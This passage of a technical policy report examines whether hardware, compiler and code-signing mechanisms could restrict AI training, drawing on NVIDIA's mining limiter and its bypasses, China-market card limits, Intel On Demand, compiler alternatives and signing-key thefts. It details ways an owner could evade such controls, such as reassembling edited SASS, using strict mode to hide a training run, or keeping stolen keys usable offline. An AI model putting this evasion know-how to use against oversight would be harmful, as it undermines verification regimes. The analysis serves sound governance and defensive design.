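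NVIDIA put another version of the limiter on two cards that came out in 2022, the RTX 3050 and a 12 GB model of the RTX 3080. Less than five months later, on 19 May, NiceHash released a 90% unlock, according to TechPowerUp's *NiceHash Unlocks 90% of LHRv3 Restriction for NVIDIA GPUs* (2022). Tom's Hardware's *NiceHash Announces 90% LHRv3 Unlock for RTX 3050 and 3080 12GB* (2022) gives few details of how the unlock worked, so it is unclear whether the mining programs disabled the limiter or disguised the work so that the limiter missed it. The difference matters for AI chips because better signatures could prevent software from disabling a limiter but not from disguising its work.

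Ethereum abandoned mining on 15 September 2022, which ended the contest. Four weeks later, NVIDIA released driver 522.25 without the limiter and, according to TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA Removes Hashrate Limiter for RTX 30-series LHR GPUs* (2022), didn't mention the change in the release notes. In PC Gamer's test of the new driver, reported in *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022), the hash rate on Ethereum Classic, a smaller cryptocurrency with a nearly identical algorithm, rose from 75 to 103 MH/s.

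The limiter had existed for just under 20 months. Most of the cards that had it mined at half speed for less than three months, then at about 30% below full speed for nearly nine more. This must have put off some buyers, but it is hard to tell how many more cards reached gamers, because card prices fell in 2022 as cryptocurrencies lost value. The limiter also never slowed the mining of most other cryptocurrencies.

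### Limits on AI work in cards for China

NVIDIA has since applied limits to AI work. US export rules restrict the performance of chips sold to China, so NVIDIA makes special versions of its fastest gaming cards for that market. The RTX 4090D had 12.8% fewer cores than the RTX 4090. NVIDIA disables cores on a finished chip, typically by blowing fuses, and owners can't re-enable them. But owners could recover the lost performance by raising the card's power limit and running it faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters*.

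The next card, the RTX 5090D, kept all its cores and had a fixed power limit. NVIDIA cut its AI rating by 29%, from 3,352 to 2,375 trillion operations per second, without explaining how. One user of the Chinese forum Chiphell wrote that the card locked itself about three seconds after it detected AI inference or mining, and that it would not work alongside other GPUs. Generative AI was apparently unaffected, which is odd for a limit on AI work, so either the detection was very narrow or the user's account was incomplete. NVIDIA has not confirmed any of these details.

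The later RTX 5090 D v2 also has less memory, 24 GB instead of 32 GB. Peddie (2026), in *Second best not good enough, says China*, writes that NVIDIA locked the card's AI speed in firmware. Neither article describes a successful unlock. Researchers may have few chances to look for one, because Chinese customs began refusing imports of the v2 in May 2026.

### Features that NVIDIA reserves for expensive cards

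NVIDIA sells software that divides one GPU into several virtual GPUs, each assigned to a different virtual machine, so a company can run many employees' desktops on one card. The driver in each virtual machine has to obtain a licence from a server run by either the customer or NVIDIA. Without a licence, the virtual GPU works normally for 20 minutes and then slows down. After a day, it updates the screen only three times a second.

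The driver enforces the licence, and host software also refused to create virtual GPUs on consumer cards, which it recognised by model number. In 2021, a programmer using the name Dual Coder published vgpu_unlock, which intercepted the model number and replaced it with that of a data-centre card built on a similar chip. Volunteers later wrote a substitute for the licence server. However, vgpu_unlock only works on consumer cards up to the Turing generation, because virtual GPUs on newer cards depend on a hardware function that consumer cards don't offer.

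Direct copying between GPUs matters more for AI, because GPUs that train a model together have to exchange gradients. NVIDIA's data-centre cards can write straight into one another's memory. NVIDIA's driver didn't allow this on the RTX 4090, released in October 2022, so the data had to take a slower route through the host's memory.

In April 2024, tiny corp, an American company that builds AI computers from gaming cards, published a modified copy of NVIDIA's open-source kernel-mode driver that made direct copying work on the RTX 4090. The company explained that the card lacked the circuit older cards used for this, but the driver already contained another method, written for the H100. The RTX 4090's hardware could use that method too. The limit was therefore partly in the hardware, but changing the driver was enough to remove it.

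Consumer cards are also slow at double-precision (64-bit) arithmetic, which scientists use for simulations but AI models rarely need. An H100 does 64-bit arithmetic at half the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, and an RTX 4090 at one sixty-fourth. Software cannot remove this limit, because NVIDIA builds very few 64-bit circuits into its gaming chips.

Software can work around the shortage of 64-bit arithmetic by storing each number as the sum of two 32-bit numbers. Adding two numbers stored this way takes about 20 ordinary 32-bit instructions. The RTX 4090 can start about 41 trillion 32-bit instructions a second, so it could do about 2 trillion of these additions a second, compared with about 0.65 trillion on its 64-bit circuits. The workaround is about three times as fast, though its results are slightly less precise.

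In 2013, NVIDIA sold the same chip with two different limits on double-precision speed. The GTX Titan had a setting in the driver's control panel that turned on fast double precision. The GTX 780 had no such setting and ran double precision at one eighth of the Titan's rate per clock cycle. NVIDIA did not explain how it enforced the difference, and no public unlock for the GTX 780 seems to have appeared.

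### Intel's paid activation

In 2010, Intel offered owners of its Pentium G6951 processor a $50 code that unlocked 1 MB of extra cache and the ability to run two threads per core, according to TechPowerUp. TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement* says Intel quickly withdrew the offer after hostile reviews.

Intel returned to the idea with its server processors, under the name Software Defined Silicon and later Intel On Demand. Intel offered it on the 4th and 5th generations of its Xeon processors, for circuits that speed up tasks such as copying data. Customers could pay once or pay for the time they used. Box (2022), in *Intel Software Defined Silicon*, a set of additions to Linux, describes how an activation works:

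1. Software on the computer writes a certificate containing a key into permanent memory inside the processor.
2. The software then passes the processor a token for the feature that the customer has bought.
3. The processor's own hardware checks the token against the key. If the token is valid, the processor changes its configuration, and the feature works after the computer has been switched off and on again.

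The Linux driver only carries messages and doesn't decide whether a token is valid, so a customer would gain nothing by rewriting it. In the mining limiter, by contrast, NVIDIA's driver did at least part of the detecting.

Intel (2022) also documents a meter that records how long the customer uses each feature, measured in seconds by default. The processor can produce a signed report with hashes of its licence record and its meter readings. Renewable licences for AI chips would need most of these parts, which Intel had already built into processors on sale.

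Intel On Demand seems to have failed commercially, and TechSpot reports that Intel closed the project's public code repository on 10 November 2025. Critics objected that customers were paying for circuits they had already bought, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*. The article mentions no successful bypass, but the lock may never have faced a serious attack, because a customer who wanted the locked features could buy a more expensive processor.

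### A limit that exists only on paper

In December 2017, NVIDIA changed the licence for its GeForce gaming card driver to prohibit using the software in data centres, except for blockchain processing. It said at the time that it didn't intend to stop researchers from using the cards for smaller-scale, non-commercial work.

Nothing in the card or the driver enforces the clause. The hardware doesn't detect what kind of building it is in, so users had no technical restriction to remove. A customer who ignores the clause breaks only the software licence, because they own the card outright, but the card is of little use for AI without that software. NVIDIA's licences also restrict what developers may do with its compilers.

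Rental services such as Vast.ai and RunPod have for years offered GeForce cards by the hour to customers who use them for AI. Large cloud companies mostly buy data-centre cards. They may do so for reasons other than the clause, such as more memory and faster links between cards, but a large company also has more to lose in a dispute with its main supplier. The clause probably has most effect on companies that NVIDIA could easily find and refuse to supply.

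### Which limits held

| Restriction | Where the limit is | What users achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Slow double precision, RTX 4090 | Silicon | They can't remove it, but software can imitate 64-bit numbers |
| Fewer cores, RTX 4090D | The chip, probably fuses | They couldn't restore the cores, but recovered the speed by raising the power limit |
| Intel On Demand | A licence check in the processor's hardware | No reported bypass |
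| Mining limiter, RTX 30 series | Driver, firmware and chip together | Full speed on some cards after about 11 months; 90% on the last version in under five months |
| AI limit, RTX 5090D and v2 | Firmware for the v2; not confirmed for the original | No reported bypass |
| Virtual GPUs on consumer cards | Driver and other host software | Removed in 2021, up to the Turing generation |
| Direct copying between RTX 4090s | Mostly the driver | Removed about 18 months after the card came out |
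| Data-centre clause | Contract | Nothing to remove; some companies ignore it |

Users defeated the limits that depended on a driver, though it sometimes took them more than a year. The owner of a computer controls its driver, so they could keep trying. Limits built into the silicon stayed in place, and users got around them only by reaching the same result another way.

The effectiveness of signed firmware is harder to judge, because the mining limiter combined it with a driver. No one is known to have forged NVIDIA's signature. Lapsus$, the group that stole data from NVIDIA in 2022, threatened to publish a way around the limiter, but mining companies bypassed it without the group's help. The known failure of the signature check was that it also accepted NVIDIA's own faulty driver.

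Intel's restriction was easier to enforce than the mining limit. The hardware kept a feature off until it received a valid token, so it didn't need to identify what the customer's program was doing. The mining limiter left the card at full speed unless it detected mining, so an attacker only had to avoid detection. Of the commercial limits with a documented history, the mining limiter is the closest to a chip that detects AI training, but it only had to detect one published algorithm that miners couldn't alter.

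### Why mining is an imperfect guide

Most of the people who attacked these limits were hobbyists, miners and small software companies. A state could spend far more and take chips apart in a laboratory, which Intel's lock and NVIDIA's fuses might not survive. Miners had one advantage over a state because they shared their discoveries, so a single unlock could reach thousands of cards within days. That also meant NVIDIA learned of each unlock from the news. A state would have to find its own way around a limit, but it would keep quiet about it, so an inspector might never find out.

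NVIDIA also had a weaker motive than a government would. It wanted to make mining less profitable, and a card that mined at 70% of its normal speed still did that to some extent. A treaty that banned large training runs would gain little from slowing them by 30%. NVIDIA had no legal duty to keep the limiter working, and it dropped it as soon as Ethereum no longer needed miners. Export rules give it a stronger reason to maintain the limits on the cards it sells in China, since it could lose the right to sell them.

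AI workloads vary much more than mining does. A developer can change a model's architecture, number format, batch size or optimiser and still train a useful model, and a detector that covered all these variations would risk slowing down ordinary scientific work. But mining is easier to hide than a large training run, because each card works independently and a miner with 1,000 cards can run them as 1,000 separate computers. The chips in a large training run have to work together, so the cluster's power use and network traffic can reveal the run even when detectors on the individual chips can't.

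## Could the makers of compilers control what runs?

Miners weakened NVIDIA's mining limiter partly because they controlled the computer that its driver ran on. A compiler is also ordinary software, but it is harder to replace because every kernel must be translated into SASS, and NVIDIA publishes little about how SASS works. According to *CuAsmRL* (2025), which describes a system for tuning GPU machine code, only NVIDIA's closed-source program ptxas can translate PTX into SASS.

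Even companies that write their own compilers mostly stop at PTX. Modular, which makes the Mojo programming language, builds NVIDIA's PTX compiler into its product. Modular's *Support for older NVIDIA GPUs and drivers in Mojo and MAX* explains that the company had to adopt the CUDA 13 version of that compiler to support new chips, but this version doesn't work with GPUs older than Turing or drivers older than version 580. Customers with older cards can install a separate copy of ptxas, but that also comes from NVIDIA.

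A government that wanted rules about AI code could deal with a few compiler makers instead of thousands of developers. NVIDIA could put a rule into a compiler within weeks or months, whereas a new chip feature would take years to reach customers.

### What each compiler receives

ptxas receives the text of individual kernels. The text contains every instruction, but it doesn't show how often the host will launch the kernel or which other kernels belong to the same model. It may not even give the sizes of the tables, because a kernel can take those as arguments. NVIDIA also compiles cuBLAS before shipping it, so most of the arithmetic in a training run may never pass through the customer's copy of ptxas.

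*Advancing GPU Programming with the CUDA Tile IR Backend for OpenAI Triton* describes a newer format that gives NVIDIA's compiler slightly more information. With it, Triton can send operations on whole blocks of data to the compiler instead of PTX instructions for single threads. This makes a matrix multiplication easier to recognise, but the compiler still does not receive the whole model.

XLA, an open-source compiler that began at Google, starts from a graph, a list of a model's operations that shows which result feeds into which. OpenXLA's *XLA:GPU Architecture Overview* uses this line of Python as an example:

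result = −((a @ b) × 0.125)

XLA's input for this line gives the size of `a` as 1,024 rows and 512 columns of 8-bit integers, and the size of `b` as 512 rows and 2,048 columns of 16-bit numbers. From those sizes, anyone can calculate that the multiplication takes about 2.1 billion operations. XLA then merges all the steps into a single kernel and, on an NVIDIA GPU, uses Triton to produce the PTX. ptxas receives the kernel without the graph.

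Developers who use JAX, Google's Python framework, often compile a whole training step at once. The graph then includes the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight update, and can show how the developer has divided the work among chips. Such a graph is far better evidence of training than a list of kernel hashes, but it doesn't include the training text or the number of times the step will run.

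An owner could avoid giving XLA the full graph. Google's conference slides *TorchTPU* (2026) describe a "strict" mode in which PyTorch sends operations to Google's AI chips, called TPUs, one at a time. Another mode collects several operations and compiles them together, which the slides report makes programs 50% to more than 100% faster. An owner who chose strict mode to hide a training run would therefore give up at least a third of the speed. Sending medium-sized groups of operations would lose less speed and still hide the overall structure.

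Google keeps the last stage of XLA for TPUs closed-source. In *How to build for TPU ?*, a discussion on the project's GitHub page, a developer explains that customers receive it as a compiled file. That file runs on the machine they rent, and they can study what it produces. Toulme rented a TPU for less than a dollar and followed eight lines of Python through four layers of the compiler, down to 250 bundles of machine instructions.

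Amazon's cloud division, AWS, makes AI chips called Trainium and Inferentia. Its software, Neuron, also uses a graph. PyTorch traces the model to produce an XLA graph, and a compiler called neuronx-cc turns the graph into a file that the chip's runtime software loads. AWS says most customers never call neuronx-cc directly, but they can run it from the command line. Customers can also write their own kernels. AWS (2025) announced an open-source compiler for these in December 2025, initially as a private test version.

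CANN, Huawei's software for its Ascend chips, can compile either a whole model or single operators. Huawei said in 2025 that it would publish much of CANN's source code and open the interfaces to its compiler.

AMD went further with ROCm, its equivalent of CUDA. *ROCm 10.0* describes an open-source collection of software that AMD now builds with an open-source system. AMD also publishes manuals for its GPUs' machine code. If AMD added a rule to the compiler, a customer could delete the rule and rebuild the compiler.

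| Compiler | Usual input | Who runs it | Other routes for the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's ptxas and the driver's JIT compiler | Individual kernels in PTX | The customer, on any computer; NVIDIA for its own libraries | Independent compilers and assemblers |
| Google's XLA for TPUs | A graph of the model or part of it | The customer, usually on a machine rented from Google | Smaller graphs or hand-written kernels, which Google's closed software also compiles |
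| AWS's neuronx-cc | A graph of the model | The customer, usually through PyTorch | Kernels written with AWS's separate kernel tools |
| Huawei's CANN | A graph or single operators | Whoever operates the Ascend machine | Custom operators |
| AMD's ROCm compiler | Individual kernels | The customer, on any computer | A modified copy of the compiler |

### What a vendor could add

The simplest addition would be a log of compilations. Each time ptxas ran, it could send NVIDIA the PTX or a hash of it, and the chip wouldn't have to change. But the log wouldn't show what ran, because a developer can compile a kernel once on a laptop and launch it on 10,000 GPUs for months. Compilers also save their results for reuse, and several machines can share PyTorch's saved TPU programs. An owner could also avoid the log by disconnecting the computer from the internet before compiling.

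A compiler could also refuse to compile certain code. ptxas would have little basis for deciding what to refuse, but XLA could look for a backward pass followed by a weight update. This wouldn't require a change to the chip either, as long as customers used the current compiler. But a customer could avoid the rule by keeping an older copy, because an H100 doesn't check which program produced a kernel.

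New chips are an exception, because an old copy of ptxas can't produce SASS for a generation released after it. A developer could still supply old PTX, but the driver's JIT compiler would have to translate it, and NVIDIA could put the same rule in that compiler. If NVIDIA introduced the rule with a new generation, it would therefore bind most customers until outsiders worked out the new machine code.

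If a compiler signed its output, the chip could check it, but NVIDIA would also have to build the signature check and memory rule that its GPUs lack. The signature would prove only that the approved compiler had produced the SASS, not what the kernel was for.

The signing key couldn't simply be part of ptxas, because the customer has the file and could extract the key. The compiler would have to run on NVIDIA's own servers or in a protected environment.

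Direct3D 12, the part of Windows that many games use to reach the GPU, normally accepts a compiled program only if it carries a hash from Microsoft's validation tool. The hash is meant to keep malformed programs away from graphics drivers. Because computing it required no secret key, outside developers were able to work out the method and produce the hashes themselves. Microsoft published the method in 2025.

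The last option is for the compiler to write an identifier into each kernel, such as a customer number or a hash of the source code. An inspector who found the kernel later could then trace it. Gai (2026) found in *Learning Exact NVIDIA SASS Encoders with F2 Linear Algebra* that each of 30,491 sections of NVIDIA Blackwell machine code had a matching section in an undocumented format. Nothing suggests that these matching sections identify customers, but they show how easily a compiler can add data that most developers never notice.

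The chip's owner could delete an identifier stored beside the code, since it wouldn't have to reach the GPU. If the compiler hid the identifier in the instructions, for example in its choice of registers, the owner would have to rewrite them to remove it. The chip could report identifiers to an inspector, but the owner could copy one from an approved kernel into another unless the identifier was a signature over the code.

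Google and AWS are in a better position than NVIDIA to enforce such rules, because they rent out chips in their own data centres. Either company could compile every model on its own servers and let its machines load only the resulting code. The check would have to be in the chip's firmware or in the layer beneath the customer's virtual machine. NVIDIA has no such control over an H100 in someone else's building, and a rule in ptxas would bind only customers who chose to use a version that included it.

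### Ways around NVIDIA's compiler

Engineers have been writing their own assemblers for NVIDIA chips for at least a decade. An assembler turns readable SASS instructions into the bits that the chip executes. NVIDIA provides a program that does the reverse, nvdisasm, but no public assembler for its recent data-centre chips. Maxas, from 2015, and later projects such as TuringAs relied on rules that people had worked out by hand. Each new generation of chips required more of this work.

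Gai's F2Asm automates it. Every SASS instruction on recent chips is 128 bits long. The program takes kernels that NVIDIA or others have already compiled and uses nvdisasm to convert them to text, which gives it millions of pairs of instructions and bit patterns. It assumes that each type of instruction follows a rule of this form:

instruction bits = fixed pattern ⊕ one further pattern for each operand bit that is 1

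The symbol ⊕ means that a 1 in the second pattern flips the corresponding bit in the first. If changing the destination register from R4 to R5 flips a certain bit, the same change must flip that bit in every instruction of that type. F2Asm solves the resulting equations and rejects any instruction whose encoding its examples don't determine.

Gai trained F2Asm for Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin chips on 3,225 files. F2Asm converted all the files to text and back, and the resulting 3.4 billion bytes of machine code matched the originals exactly. The Rubin examples came from a preview version of CUDA. The shared Rubin version initially recognised only 81.5% of the instructions in one unfamiliar library and 85.4% in another, but adding examples from 24 more files let it recognise the rest. NVIDIA therefore gives outsiders the material to learn a new instruction format whenever it ships unencrypted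 libraries.

Even nvdisasm contains useful text descriptions of the instructions, which it expands in memory as it runs. *Automated Instruction Encoding Synthesis for Modern GPU ISA Compression* (2026) turns these descriptions into an open specification that other programs can read.

F2Asm can't fully replace ptxas, because it can't translate PTX and doesn't work out the timing information that each instruction needs. But an owner could have ptxas compile a harmless kernel, edit the SASS and use F2Asm to reassemble the file. This would get around a refusal and could remove a hidden identifier. Honest developers also have a reason to edit SASS. Gai reports that the system in *CuAsmRL* made a set of language-model kernels 9% faster on average by reordering their instructions.

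Mesa, a collection of open-source graphics drivers, includes a complete compiler called NAK that produces SASS without ptxas. Its NVIDIA driver, NVK, supports GPUs from the Maxwell generation onwards through Vulkan, a standard for graphics and general computation. According to Mesa, support for a new generation can take up to a year after launch because the developers need hardware and documentation from NVIDIA. NVK can also load NVIDIA's precompiled CUDA files, according to Tom's Hardware's *Open-source Vulkan driver NVK gains experimental DLSS support*. This experimental feature supports an image-sharpening tool for games, but it shows that such files can run without NVIDIA's user-mode driver.

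Tinygrad, a small AI framework from tiny corp, can launch kernels on some NVIDIA GPUs without the CUDA runtime, and it can use NAK to compile them. Few developers of large models are likely to choose this route while NVIDIA's tools remain available, because NVIDIA has spent years tuning cuBLAS and similar libraries. A state that had lost access to those tools would have more reason to invest in this route.

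Two other projects let CUDA programs run on AMD chips. Spectral Compute, a London company with about 30 employees, sells a compiler called SCALE that accepts CUDA source code. *Cross-Vendor GPU Programming*, a research paper on SCALE, reports that the compiler supports four generations of AMD chips and 13 widely used programs or libraries. In 2026, TechSpot reported that support for PyTorch was still only planned. In the company's own tests, SCALE ran up to almost six times as fast as AMD's conversion tool.

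ZLUDA translates programs that NVIDIA's tools have already compiled. AMD paid for its development, stopped in 2024 and then made the developer, Andrzej Janik, withdraw the code it had funded. Janik rebuilt ZLUDA with money from another sponsor. That funding has also ended, and Tom's Hardware's *CUDA emulator for AMD GPUs Zluda loses funding with v6 release* describes the project as a hobby again. If NVIDIA's compiler rejected certain kernels, owners could use tools like SCALE and ZLUDA to move them to chips without that rule.

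DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used "customized PTX" in the kernels that pass data between GPUs, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Each GPU set aside 20 of its multiprocessors for this communication, and the custom instructions reduced its interference with the others. Some press reports in early 2025 wrongly concluded that DeepSeek had bypassed CUDA. PTX is part of CUDA, and NVIDIA's compiler still has to turn it into SASS. A log in ptxas could therefore have recorded these kernels, though it would have shown mostly code for moving data.

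### What NVIDIA's licence forbids

NVIDIA can also use contracts to discourage people from avoiding its compiler. NVIDIA's *EULA* (2025), the licence for CUDA 13.0, allows developers to use the tools only to make applications for systems with NVIDIA GPUs. It forbids reverse engineering or disassembling any part of the tools, or bypassing their security mechanisms. If NVIDIA added a check to ptxas, removing it would probably breach the licence.

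Another clause forbids disassembling the compiler's output, the kernels that developers produce, in order to translate them for another company's chips. The rule had been on NVIDIA's website since 2021, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Halts The Use of CUDA On Other Platforms*, but it attracted attention in 2024, when a software engineer noticed it in the installed files. Tom's Hardware thought the likely targets were ZLUDA and some Chinese GPU makers.

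The clause doesn't cover SCALE in the same way, because SCALE starts from the developer's source code. Spectral Compute's *Unpacking SCALE* (2024) adds that the company built it without NVIDIA's tools, in a "cleanroom", meaning its engineers had no access to NVIDIA's code. The clause also doesn't address disassembling a kernel to change it and run it on another NVIDIA GPU. F2Asm's position is less certain because Gai trained it partly on disassembled copies of cuBLAS, one of NVIDIA's own tools, although NVIDIA supplies the disassembler.

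NVIDIA can end the licence if it decides to stop providing the tools in a particular country. Users there would have to destroy their copies, although the licence doesn't affect applications they have already distributed. A company with foreign customers might comply, but a state already breaking an agreement to limit its AI training would probably ignore a software licence too.

### Wrong refusals and rival products

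A compiler that refuses code will sometimes refuse the wrong code. Suppose it wrongly rejects one harmless kernel in every 1,000, and the mistakes are independent. The PyTorch program that Han and colleagues studied uses 66 different kernels, so its chance of losing at least one would be:

1 − 0.999⁶⁶ ≈ 6.4%

The whole program could then fail. A rule that detected training in XLA graphs would have a worse problem. A weather model also has a backward pass and a weight update, so the rule would reject every such model unless somebody had approved an exception. The developer would have little legal remedy, because the CUDA licence limits NVIDIA's total liability to $10.

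With logging, a false alarm needn't interrupt anyone's work. Logging would also work reasonably well on people who weren't trying to hide, such as a company that had misunderstood a reporting rule. The compiler is probably a better place for such logging than the chip, because the vendor can correct a bad detection rule in the next release.

But a log that contained customers' code would let the vendor see its competitors' code. NVIDIA makes AI models and software libraries as well as chips, and some of its customers design chips to replace NVIDIA's. Google and AWS rent chips to companies whose models compete with their own. A vendor with the power to refuse code could also delay a rival's kernels for review and approve its own at once. NVIDIA already uses its licence clause about translation to protect its chip business. France's competition authority expressed concern in 2024 about the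 AI industry's dependence on CUDA.

A government could reduce this risk by having an independent body write and publish the rules and requiring vendors to treat their own kernels like everyone else's. An outsider would also need access to the compiler's source code to check that it followed those rules. The compiler could send the vendor only hashes, which would keep customers' code private but make the log much less informative.

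## Who would hold the signing keys, and how could they be stolen or misused?

An independent body could write the rules that a compiler enforces, but a chip that runs only signed kernels also needs someone to sign them. The chip checks each kernel's signature with a public key and runs any kernel that passes, even if the signer approved it by mistake or a thief signed it with a stolen secret key.

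### What a signature would mean

Most software signatures today identify only the publisher. A certificate authority such as DigiCert checks that an applicant is a real business and issues it a certificate. The business then signs its own programs without the authority seeing the code. If kernel signatures worked this way, an inspector would learn only which registered developer a kernel came from. For a signature to show approval, the signer would have to examine each kernel first. Even then, an approved matrix multiplication kernel could be used in a banned model.

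NVIDIA would be the simplest choice of signer. It already holds the key that signs its GPUs' firmware, and its signature could mean that a kernel came from its own compiler or from a customer with an account. But an inspector would also be relying on the chip maker for honest evidence. CENSUS points out that Intel can derive the private key that certifies each processor's attestation key, so it could alter an attestation report and sign it again without breaking the chain of certificates. CENSUS considers this unlikely, but outsiders could not detect it from the signatures alone.

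A government's signature would amount to a licence to run the code. If the US Commerce Department signed kernels, prosecutors could go after a company that evaded the check. A customer in Malaysia would need US permission for every new program, and the US government could keep a list of what the customer ran.

An international body's signature would mean that a kernel met rules several states had agreed on. The United States and China might both accept such a signer for chips in each other's data centres, but they would be very unlikely to agree on a key held by either government. No such body exists. If one were created, its members would have to decide what happens when one of them objects to a kernel that the others accept.

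The owner's organisation could also sign the code, and its signature would mean that a colleague had reviewed it, which helps against malware. Purism, which sells computers with firmware called PureBoot, argues in *No Central Signing Keys in PureBoot* that owners are safer with their own keys because they can replace a key that leaks. Purism is describing its own product, but the argument holds for a cooperating owner. An inspector would learn nothing from the signature, because an adversarial owner would sign anything.

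A careful owner can still be harmed by a supplier's mistake. In late 2025, buyers of two NovaCustom laptop models could choose to burn the manufacturer's key hash into their machine's fuses at home. 3mdeb, which develops the firmware, reports in *Dasharo TrustRoot Ephemeral Key Incident* (2025) that it published a file signed with a temporary test key because an engineer confused two similar file names. Anyone who used the file between 24 October and 5 December fused the wrong hash. 3mdeb had already deleted the secret half of the test key, so nobody could sign an update for those laptops again, and the only full remedy was a new mainboard.

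### How signers have lost control

The criminal group Lapsus$ attacked NVIDIA on 23 February 2022, according to Vumetric's *Nvidia’s Stolen Code-Signing Certs Used to Sign Malware* (2022), and a week later demanded that the company make its drivers open source. The files it leaked included two of NVIDIA's code-signing certificates and the means to sign with them. Within days, programs that NVIDIA hadn't written appeared with signatures from these certificates. Threatpost lists the password-stealing tool Mimikatz, several programs for controlling a victim's computer remotely, and a Windows driver.

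Both certificates had expired, one of them in 2014. Windows normally rejects software signed with an expired certificate, but Vumetric's *Leaked stolen Nvidia key can sign Windows malware* (2022) quotes an exception in Microsoft's policy for drivers with certain certificates issued before 29 July 2015. The exception was presumably meant to keep old hardware working, but it also applied to drivers signed by the thieves. The stolen certificates were for signing Windows software, not GPU firmware.

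The theft from MSI, a Taiwanese computer maker, exposed keys for firmware, a deeper layer of the machine. MSI used Intel Boot Guard, a form of secure boot in which the manufacturer burns a hash of its public key into fuses and the processor rejects early firmware signed with any other key. In April 2023, the ransomware group Money Message attacked MSI and released 1.5 terabytes of its files. Matrosov and Pagani (2025), in *Repeatable Supply Chain Security Failures in Firmware Key Management*, counted four secret Boot Guard keys in the archive, affecting 116 MSI devices, and 27 keys for signing firmware images, affecting 57 products. A thief would still have to get the malicious firmware onto a victim's machine, which Schneier (2023), in *Micro-Star International Signing Key Stolen*, says is not easy. But he also quotes Matrosov's warning that MSI had no automated patching like Dell's or HP's.

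Clevo, which builds laptops for other brands, included two secret Boot Guard keys in a firmware update that customers could download. Binarly, the firm where Matrosov and Pagani work, found the keys. It also found 15 firmware images for Gigabyte devices that relied on them. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates reports of security flaws, published a notice in October 2025, *Clevo UEFI firmware embedded BootGuard keys compromising Clevo's implementation of BootGuard*. Clevo had reportedly withdrawn the file by then, but it had announced no remedy for machines already in use.

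Secure Boot, which checks the software that starts a PC's operating system, has a master key called the platform key. AMI, a firmware supplier, gave computer makers test versions labelled "DO NOT TRUST", which they were supposed to replace. Some didn't, which led to the vulnerability known as PKfail. CERT/CC's *Insecure Platform Key (PK) used in UEFI system firmware signature* (2024) explains that nothing in the process automatically caught the mistake.

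The secret half of one test key then appeared on the code-sharing site GitHub, encrypted with only a four-character password (Schneier, 2024, *Compromising the Secure Boot Process*). According to the slides *PKfail* (2024), the repository dated from January 2023 and was deleted in May, and firmware had contained this key since 2018. Binarly made the problem public in July 2024, when it affected around 10% of firmware. By May 2025, Binarly had found no affected devices among that year's releases.

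In May and June 2023, hackers whom US investigators link to China read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, using login tokens they had signed with a Microsoft key from 2016. Nobody knows how they got the key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a US government inquiry, lists among the victims Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, whose department runs the export controls on AI chips.

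Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. It replaced such keys by hand, and after one replacement contributed to a major outage, it stopped replacing them. It had no alerts about the age of its active keys. The key was meant to work only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it open government mailboxes as well.

The State Department discovered the intrusion through an alert rule it had written itself, using detailed logs that Microsoft sold only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft then investigated 46 theories of how the key was stolen. Nine months later, it still could not say how or when the hackers got it.

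Attackers can obtain signing certificates without stealing an existing key, as one did from DigiCert in 2026. On 2 April, the attacker contacted DigiCert's support staff and sent a program disguised as a customer's screenshot. Security software blocked the first four attempts, but the fifth infected an analyst's machine, according to Botcrawl's *DigiCert Revokes 60 Code Signing Certificates After Support Malware Incident*. The attacker found codes for certificates that DigiCert had approved but not yet delivered, used the codes to claim the certificates, and signed malware with them. DigiCert revoked 60 certificates. Cybersecurity Help's *DigiCert breach leads to theft of code signing certs* says 27 of them were directly linked to the attack.

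A group that Microsoft calls Fox Tempest sold malware signing as a service for about a year, until Microsoft disrupted it in May 2026. The group obtained more than a thousand certificates from Microsoft's own signing service, very likely with the stolen identities of people or firms in the United States and Canada. Microsoft's *Exposing Fox Tempest* (2026) reports that the group's customers, including gangs that spread ransomware, paid thousands of dollars to have their malware signed.

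For kernels, someone obtaining a signing certificate by fraud may be a greater danger than a stolen key. An identity check is only as reliable as the documents it accepts, and a state could set up a real company to apply for certificates.

### Why a stolen key is hard to cancel

Microsoft could cancel its 2016 key in one place, because its own servers check every login. A signer of GPU kernels would have to reach each chip. Suppose one key has signed 50,000 kernels over two years, and 100,000 chips accept it. Of these, 3,000 are in isolated laboratories or other places without a network connection. One morning the signer learns that somebody has copied the key:

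1. The signer creates a new key and sends the public half to the chips. The 97,000 connected chips get it within a day.
2. It signs the 50,000 kernels again. At 100 signatures a second, this takes about eight minutes. But the signer must first be sure which 50,000 kernels it approved, since a signature made by the thief looks exactly like its own.
3. Customers install the new signatures. Some developers have closed down or left their jobs, and nobody updates their programs.
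4. The signer revokes the old key. Every kernel without a new signature stops loading on the connected chips, including honest ones.

The thief's kernels can run everywhere until the last step, when the signer revokes the stolen key. If the signer revokes it before completing the earlier steps, all 50,000 kernels stop loading at once. A training run that had already loaded its kernels could continue, but it could not restart after a crash.

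The 3,000 isolated chips never receive the message and continue to accept the stolen key. The designers could make every chip stop after, say, 30 days without contact, but that would halt honest work in the isolated laboratories. If the chips don't stop, an adversarial owner can keep using the stolen key by unplugging the network cable. Key brokers that unlock encrypted disks involve the same trade-off between control and offline use.

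A signer with good records could make the third step easier by signing a single list of the hashes of all 50,000 approved kernels. At 48 bytes per hash, the list would be 2.4 MB. Chips could then accept any kernel on the list, regardless of its old signature. Customers would not have to update each program, but the list would still have to reach the chips.

Signers can also limit the damage in advance. The table compares four arrangements for the same 50,000 kernels, assuming the signer approved them at a steady rate and 500 customers submitted 100 each.

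| Arrangement | Kernels that stop if the signer revokes one key | How long a thief could sign with it |
|---|---|---|
| One permanent key | 50,000 | Until every chip learns of the revocation |
| A new key each year | 25,000 | Up to a year |
| A new key every 72 hours | About 200 | Up to 72 hours |
| One permanent key per customer | 100 | Until every chip learns of the revocation, but only in that customer's name |

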